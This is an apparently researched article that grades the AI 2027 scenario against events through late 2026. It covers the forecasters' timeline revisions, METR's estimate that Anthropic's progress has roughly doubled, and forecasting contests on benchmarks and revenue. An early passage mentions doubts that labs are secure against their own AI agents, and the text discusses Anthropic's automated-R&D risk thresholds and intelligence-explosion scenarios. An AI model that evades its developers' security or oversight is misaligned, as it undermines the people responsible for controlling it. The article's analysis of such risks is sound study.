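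In the same chapter, OpenBrain's security reaches a level that can stop large criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, since neither seems secure against its own AI agents. In the scenario, OpenBrain's model is not stolen until February 2027.

AI 2027 was right about defence contracts, but it described slow, quiet contracting hampered mainly by bureaucracy and left out the kind of open dispute that occurred. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026, after the company refused to accept certain uses of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A federal judge blocked the designation. OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

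The scenario was right about the direction of AI's effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The bank also estimated that work on data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 above trend. The scenario's claim that the job market for junior programmers would be "in turmoil" is harder to grade. Business Standard reported in October that undergraduate enrolment in computer science had fallen by more than 12% in a year. The fall shows that students are worried, but hiring figures would be better evidence.

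Protests against AI were far smaller than AI 2027 predicted. The organisers of a march past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in early 2026 estimated that up to 500 people took part, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Another 200 marched on Virginia's state capitol against data centres. Many Americans turned against the industry in 2026, but they mostly showed it by voting. In November they voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. AI 2027 correctly predicted hostility to AI, but it predicted protests about jobs, when much of the opposition was about electricity bills, water and pollution.

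### Checks by outsiders

Johannes Haus, a consultant, keeps the most thorough independent tracker, which covered 53 predictions in spring 2026. Haus listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Those confirmed, ahead or on track made up 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of those with a clear verdict. By December the tracker covered 66 predictions, and until a few weeks earlier Haus had estimated the overall pace at about 70%, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a progress check by MIT Technology Review.

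Haus's 70% is close to the authors' 75%, but the two are not fully independent. Haus uses the authors' grades as one of the reference points, and built the tracker partly to persuade people to take the scenario seriously. AI agents collect the evidence, and Haus approves each change of grade.

In spring, Haus noticed that the dangers were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. Hacking and the dispute with the Pentagon came earlier than in the scenario, while most benchmark scores and training runs came later. A planner who used the benchmarks to decide when to prepare for AI hacking would have prepared too late.

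FutureSearch compares the story with events more loosely. Its retrospective lists an "unnerving number of parallels" but concedes that it cannot measure how many details were right. Some of the parallels are weak. In the story's May 2027 chapter, OpenBrain's project sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, and FutureSearch compares this to the government blacklisting Anthropic. The two have little in common except that both involve treating concern about safety as disloyalty. A reader could find matches this loose in almost any long story about AI and politics. FutureSearch does list China's near-absence as evidence against the scenario.

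MIT Technology Review found the scenario largely correct on revenue, power use, data-centre spending, hacking and coding, but weak on effects outside the industry. James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, told the magazine that the promised productivity gains had yet to appear. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that regulation and other bottlenecks will slow AI's effect on society.

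The failed social predictions support their view of how technology spreads. These failures are weaker evidence against the takeoff, because in the scenario AI improves itself inside one company while most of the economy has barely adapted. A government preparing for unemployment should take them into account, but they offer little reassurance about a secret leap in capability.

### One speed for a story about acceleration

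Rescaling the whole timeline by the same factor assumes that whatever slowed the first part of the scenario will slow the rest equally. But the causes of progress change partway through, because human researchers do most of the work until early 2027, after which AI does a growing share.

Suppose the first 21 months of the AI 2027 scenario take 28 months, a pace of 0.75. If AI then speeds up research exactly as the scenario describes, the remaining 11 months still take 11, and superintelligence arrives in July 2028, three months earlier than dividing all 32 months by 0.75 would suggest. If those 11 months take twice as long, it arrives in June 2029. If AI turns out to need human researchers at every step, it may not arrive for decades. The pace measured in 2026 could be the same in all three cases.

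A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* raised the related worry that a small delay could grow if the acceleration depends on reaching certain abilities first. Another said their expectations hardly differed from the scenario's until January 2027, when OpenBrain's model comes close to doing AI research without people. For that reader, two years of accurate predictions about benchmarks and revenue are no reason to expect the takeoff. Evidence about uplift is more relevant because it bears directly on whether AI is beginning to speed up its own development.

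The average also hides how much the measures differ. At the February grade for time horizon, 1.04, the scenario's January 2027 events would happen in December 2026, while at the grade for uplift, 0.17, they would happen in July 2035. Averaging speeds also gives earlier dates than averaging durations. For example, paces of 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which turns 21 months into 28. Converted separately, the two paces give 42 and 21 months, which average 31.5.

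For these reasons, the multiplier is most useful as a summary of the past. It shows that the scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred through mid-2026 but got the general course of the technology right, which few forecasts from early 2025 did in such detail. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with much confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. Grading the scenario may also soon become harder. Newsroom America relays a warning from MIT Technology Review that companies may stop releasing their best models if these become more valuable as internal tools than as products. Outsiders might then be unable to check the scenario again.

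## How the AI 2027 authors revised their dates, 2025 to 2026

While grading the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecast dates for the milestones later through 2025, then earlier through 2026. The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### The medians for each milestone

The revisions concern three milestones, and comparing dates for different milestones makes the changes look bigger or smaller than they were. AI counts as an Automated Coder (AC) if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) if a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. TED-AI, which AI Futures Project treats as AGI, is the hardest of the three to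 reach.

| Milestone | Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| AC | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| SAR | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
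| AGI (TED-AI) | November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About mid-2033 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) |

In August, Brendan Halstead, who works on the newer forecasts with them, put AC at January 2029 and, like them, expected SAR in 2027. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the original model's "superhuman coder" had been 2030. That milestone was defined differently from AC, so the difference between the 2030 date and the later AC forecast does not exactly measure a change of mind.

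The medians also don't show how much more confident Kokotajlo was than Lifland. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that all these dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, a later arrival will not show that the forecasts were wrong.

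### The December 2025 model and its later dates

The AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the two methods behind the original scenario. The model tracks effective compute and divides the future into three stages.

The first stage ends with AC, the point at which AI can take over all coding. In the model, researchers, AI assistance and computing power for experiments together produce better algorithms. The forecasters first estimated how much effective compute AI would need to reach AC by extending the trend in METR's time horizons.

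The second stage runs from AC to SAR. Coding is no longer the obstacle, so the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from the results. AI's taste improves with effective compute until it exceeds that of the best human researchers.

In the third stage, AI does the research itself and progresses from SAR to superintelligence. Better research taste makes each experiment more productive, but new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of effective compute takes less time than the last, even without extra chips. Otherwise, progress slows after an initial burst.

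The new model's dates were later in large part because it assumed much less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The bug in the April 2025 code had exaggerated that help.

Lifland pushed back his AGI median twice before the new model was finished. In July 2025 he moved it from 2031 to 2033, because of corrections to the old model and METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 after seeing intermediate results from the new model. The trial was new evidence about AI, but much of the change came from correcting and replacing a model.

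### April 2026: faster time horizons

Three months later, both forecasters moved their forecasts for AC about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster progress in coding by AI agents. METR released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

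Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require, from three years to one. He based this change on his impression of Opus 4.6, not on a measurement. Dividing the requirement by three removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, that accounts for about six months, or a third of his revision.

The forecasters also mention three weaker pieces of evidence. Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that the scenario's events were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put AC in 2028. And some company researchers they respected still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. If nobody inside the companies expected AC before 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so these researchers' views are some evidence for it. The forecasters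 gave these views little weight, which seems right, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at those companies.

### August 2026: extrapolating uplift

Time horizons are an uncertain way to predict when AC will arrive, because nobody knows which horizon AC requires or how sharply the trend bends upwards. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead therefore added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift, and they preferred uplift.

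Their simple version of the uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the excess over 1 is AI's contribution. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently made coders 2 times as fast, that the excess doubled every 5 months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The calculation is:

- The excess has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19, a factor of 19.
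- That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings.
- At 5 months each, 4.25 doublings take 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

Changing one input at a time shows which estimates matter.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
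| Current uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The finishing point matters much less than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The date depends far more on the current level of uplift, for which the evidence was poor. A METR study published in February had estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo used 2, a compromise between figures that imply dates two and a half years apart.

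The 5-month doubling time was also a compromise. The figure from Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo corrected this doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend. He then lengthened it to 5, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that a constant tendency to exaggerate would not necessarily distort the growth rate much, so the surveys could be more useful for estimating the trend than the level.

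All three ways of dating AC gave similar results, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the three differ only in how they set the effective compute that AC requires. The rest of the model is the same, including its assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow, so an error there would shift all three dates together.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence that changed these forecasts most came from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

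METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR settled on a speed-up of about 2 for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

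METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that might help other developers. METR could reveal that there were redactions and share its main conclusions. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.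 Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it might reach this threshold imminently, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

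### From a doubled pace to SAR in 2027

Doubling the rate of overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The first step in Cotra's three-step explanation is that overall progress combines better algorithms with more training computation. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times because the size and causes of the acceleration were uncertain.

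Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally:

progress in algorithms = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power keeps growing on its previous trend, doubling the pace of progress requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up keeps growing. Cotra settled on a speed-up of roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Each researcher would in effect get ten working days for every calendar day, which is worth more than a team of ten because there is no team to coordinate.

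In August, Kokotajlo had estimated an uplift of only 2, and for coding alone. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was currently making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (The excess over the old rate is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the fastest of the three, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

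The team then used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
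| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

For the last method, the team kept the old model and discarded the simulated runs in which AI's effect in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. In most of the remaining runs, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's, so SAR was only months away. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because it implied slower growth than most of those runs had.

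The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them use data from Anthropic. Several also leave out further acceleration from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress if the starting data are right. The 2027 forecast therefore depends heavily on how much to trust METR's estimate.

An invented calculation shows how much trust the authors needed. Suppose the old model was right to give a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the real speed-up were smaller. The chance that it is true then rises to

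(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

The authors could go well above that only if they believed either that METR would hardly ever make such a mistake or that their own model had been badly wrong. They looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions. Distrusting it was reasonable, since it had replaced another faulty model less than a year before. But that distrust also counts against the February 2027 date, which comes from unusual runs of the same failed model.

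The most likely source of error is the assumption that moved the dates later in December 2025, which was that AI would speed up research only modestly before it automated coding. The original scenario assumed larger speed-ups. Its authors were right to lower them for 2025, but they seem to have applied the lower estimate too far into 2026.

### Objections to the November forecast

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out extra computing power for training but not for experiments. He thinks it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to give its researchers more computing power if they became more productive. A model by Greenblatt implies that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with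 no additional help from AI.

This would explain a substantial part of the acceleration, but dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5, which would still be remarkable. Tadepalli's argument also implies that AI contributed indirectly, because Anthropic would have bought the extra computing power partly to make use of more productive researchers. The distinction between AI labour and computing power still matters for a forecast, because a company can keep adding AI labour cheaply but eventually has trouble buying more chips.

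Davidson (2026), who studies AI takeoff, draws nearly the opposite lesson about computing power in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson reasons that only labour had accelerated, not growth in computing power. If experiments were a severe bottleneck, the extra labour would have achieved little, so a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck. But this inference fails if Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments also grew faster. Anthropic has not published the figures on its experiments that would do much to settle the disagreement.

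Staff polls are the weakest evidence in the dispute. In October 2026, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions on Slack to report that the latest model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra noted that they fit the estimate of 10 well, and Tadepalli had used them in his earlier analysis.

Tadepalli now tests such figures by asking what people would give up to keep their AI. Suppose a team's output grows only with the square root of its size. Making everyone 7 times as fast then raises output as much as having 49 times as many people, so a company with that speed-up should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. By the same formula, that implies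 a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3.

The OpenAI result is a useful check, but its baseline is an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI. OpenAI asked how much people would sacrifice to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2, so the answer excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The result also comes from a different company, which may have benefited less. Even so, these differences probably don't fully explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

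METR (2026) had itself criticised such evidence in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Greenblatt had also been sceptical. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explained that a fourfold speed-up would mean AI helped the company as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. He thought this very unlikely at the time.

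Some evidence for a large uplift doesn't depend on how fast people feel they are working. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that researchers were then more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The assumption is generous, because AI tends to write long code.

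METR measured the acceleration from benchmark scores, so the polls also matter less to its conclusion than to Cotra's explanation of it. Even if every employee had exaggerated in the polls, the scores would still have risen faster, though it would be harder to say why.

Other critics question what the scores show. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by faster growth fits quite well. A new family of larger models could cause such a jump, which would not recur every few months. The scores from published models alone could support a similar account. Adding scores from internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and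 made a single jump harder to defend.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models had caught up with rivals' public models even though its research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI-driven research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. He concedes that a gap in internal AI probably remains. The comparison is suggestive, but a company can also catch up by spending more on computing power.

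### From automated AI research to expertise in everything

Even a correct forecast of when SAR arrives would leave the date of TED-AI uncertain. Tadepalli stresses that METR studied AI's effect on AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate this research, but think that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. METR's assessment is not evidence for or against that view.

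A month before METR published, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, made a related argument in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects AI to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier, but he does not expect it to produce models that are "dramatically different in nature".

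The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that automated research will compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. On this view, a lack of data from other fields is a research problem that better AI researchers can solve, for example by finding ways to learn from fewer examples. That is possible, but faster laboratory research does not by itself speed up clinical trials or how quickly a company gains experience with its customers.

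Davidson's position falls between these. He separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. He analyses the second claim as a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings persuaded him that the first link was much stronger than he had thought. He raised his estimates of the other two only a little, and still regards a shortage of computing power as a plausible obstacle later.

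Davidson therefore gives a much earlier date for automated research but only a moderately higher chance of an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 allows for some delay after SAR, but it still implies a substantial probability that both steps happen within about a year. METR's evidence directly supports only the first step.

### Sound updating or noise?

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to about 2030, but by November 2026 he and his colleagues were giving substantial odds to AGI before 2028. Changing direction is not a fault in itself, since evidence in 2025 suggested slower progress than the scenario had predicted and some evidence in 2026 suggested faster progress.

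A better test is whether anyone could have predicted the changes. A forecaster who gives a probability of 40% today but expects to give 60% next month should already be giving a higher one. In general, forecasters should expect their next change to be zero on average.

This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2028", but not to medians. A median usually moves later with each year that passes without AGI, so a series of small postponements can be rational.

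In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a test from the same principle. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability a forecaster gives the event. Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero when the answer is known. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster whose beliefs swing widely without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise, though one such episode could be bad luck.

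Consider an invented forecaster whose probability of AGI by the end of 2028 follows roughly Kokotajlo's course: 50%, 35%, 45%, 50% and then 75%.

| Change | Movement |
|---|---|
| 50% to 35% | 0.0225 |
| 35% to 45% | 0.0100 |
| 45% to 50% | 0.0025 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.0625 |
| Total | 0.0975 |

Uncertainty has meanwhile fallen from 0.25 to 0.1875, a reduction of 0.0625. Movement exceeds this, which may indicate overreaction, but the difference is small and the final result could reverse it. If AGI arrives in time, the last step from 75% to 100% adds 0.0625, bringing total movement to 0.16, below the full uncertainty reduction of 0.25. If it does not, the last step from 75% to 0% adds 0.5625, bringing the total to 0.66. Neither result would establish whether the forecasts overreacted, because Augenblick and Rabin's equality concerns averages over many questions.

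The order of the changes does not prove much either. Lifland moved his medians to later dates in July and November 2025, then to earlier dates in April, August and November 2026. A run of changes in one direction can mean that a forecaster updates too slowly, since each change then helps to predict the next. But a sequence with only one reversal could be chance, since five tosses of a fair coin switch between heads and tails at most once 31% of the time.

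The size of the last change is more troubling. In August, Lifland's median forecast for AC was January 2030, and he gave it only a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027. Less than three months later, he expected SAR, which comes after AC, to arrive in 2027. Either METR's assessment was extraordinarily informative or one of the two forecasts was poor.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, faults the earlier forecast. He thinks many people should have updated months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration openly. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. If that figure was credible, part of the November revision was predictable in September. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts SAR in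 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says a plan fails if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 or assumes they will not.

Tadepalli is suspicious of the more recent forecast because people's updates seem one-sided to him. He thinks they have given METR's alarming result more weight than the less dramatic evidence from OpenAI and DeepMind. If he is right, the forecast dates should on average move later again as the excitement fades.

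Both criticisms are plausible, and the record also contains mistakes of another kind. Correcting a coding bug, as the team did in 2025, changes a forecast without any news about AI. Even when such corrections improve the forecast, they add movement that new evidence doesn't justify. AI Futures Project tentatively plans to publish new dates every quarter, which would make its updating easier to judge. Another twenty revisions would take five years at that rate, and most of its current dates will have passed by then.

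## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks and revenue

A handful of people wrote *AI 2027* and judged their own forecasts. In forecasting contests, dozens or hundreds of people answer the same questions about what will happen by a given date, so researchers can also compare the accuracy of different groups. In the contests held since 2021, most forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. AI experts were often more accurate than general forecasters, but the contests included too few unrelated questions to establish which group is better.

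### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize fund, or about $20 per person for each year's question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
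|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, AI had almost reached the 52% they expected in 2025. The size of this error was partly luck, because the record score, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best was about 7%, so a one-day delay would have made the forecasters look too optimistic.

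The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, but these problems don't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The group used software without that limit and still gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would pass 50% by 2026.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts in July 2022 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, near the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and their July 2022 median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%.

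The MATH result also depended on the rules. The paper that set the record described another method that scored about 10 points higher, but the rules disqualified that method because of its training data.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. The organisers designed it to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

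By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the scores that AI systems later reached.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A fourth AI question, about a mathematics olympiad, surprised both groups even more.

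Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI because they expected more progress, but the same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant, so *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes superforecasters and experts as equals. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

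Individual forecasters, however, could not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did no better than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions, though not those about AI test scores, concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

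### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

The survey in which Kokotajlo came 41st asked 421 participants to forecast AI progress by 31 December 2025. AI Digest, which produces explainers about AI, ranked the participants on a leaderboard and had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior: 73% reported some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

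The last column of the table below gives the share of participants' 80% ranges that contained the result. Only 111 to 149 people gave usable ranges for each question.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
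| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but their overall median of 40% for FrontierMath looks better than it was because it combined opposite errors. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it.

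On SWE-bench Verified, o3 raised the starting score to 71.7%. Forecasters expected companies to train heavily for this test and the score to climb quickly towards its ceiling. Both expectations were reasonable. By Epoch AI's count, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, but no single model had solved that many.

Many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny. They made a similar mistake about biological and chemical weapons, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in this area from "medium" to "high", which it did. Here the larger mistake was about the technology, since they doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training.

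The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies' total was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the survey's figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the old number could explain nearly half of the error if forecasters took it as current. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8 times.

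Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked Metaculus users the same questions in early 2025. Their forecasts were $16.3 billion for revenue and 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as in AI Digest's survey. They predicted 65.7% for FrontierMath, which was much too high. Only 8 to 15 people answered each of these questions, so Metaculus's good result in 2023 does not guarantee accurate forecasts from a crowd this small.

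The participants overestimated public concern about AI, as *AI 2027* did. Epoch AI compares this to economists' frequent accusation that technologists overrate the importance of their technology. But these forecasters probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, yet predicted only half the actual revenue. AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and added questions about uplift.

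### The panel's forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, or LEAP, 2025). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered. The experts were computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy think tank staff.

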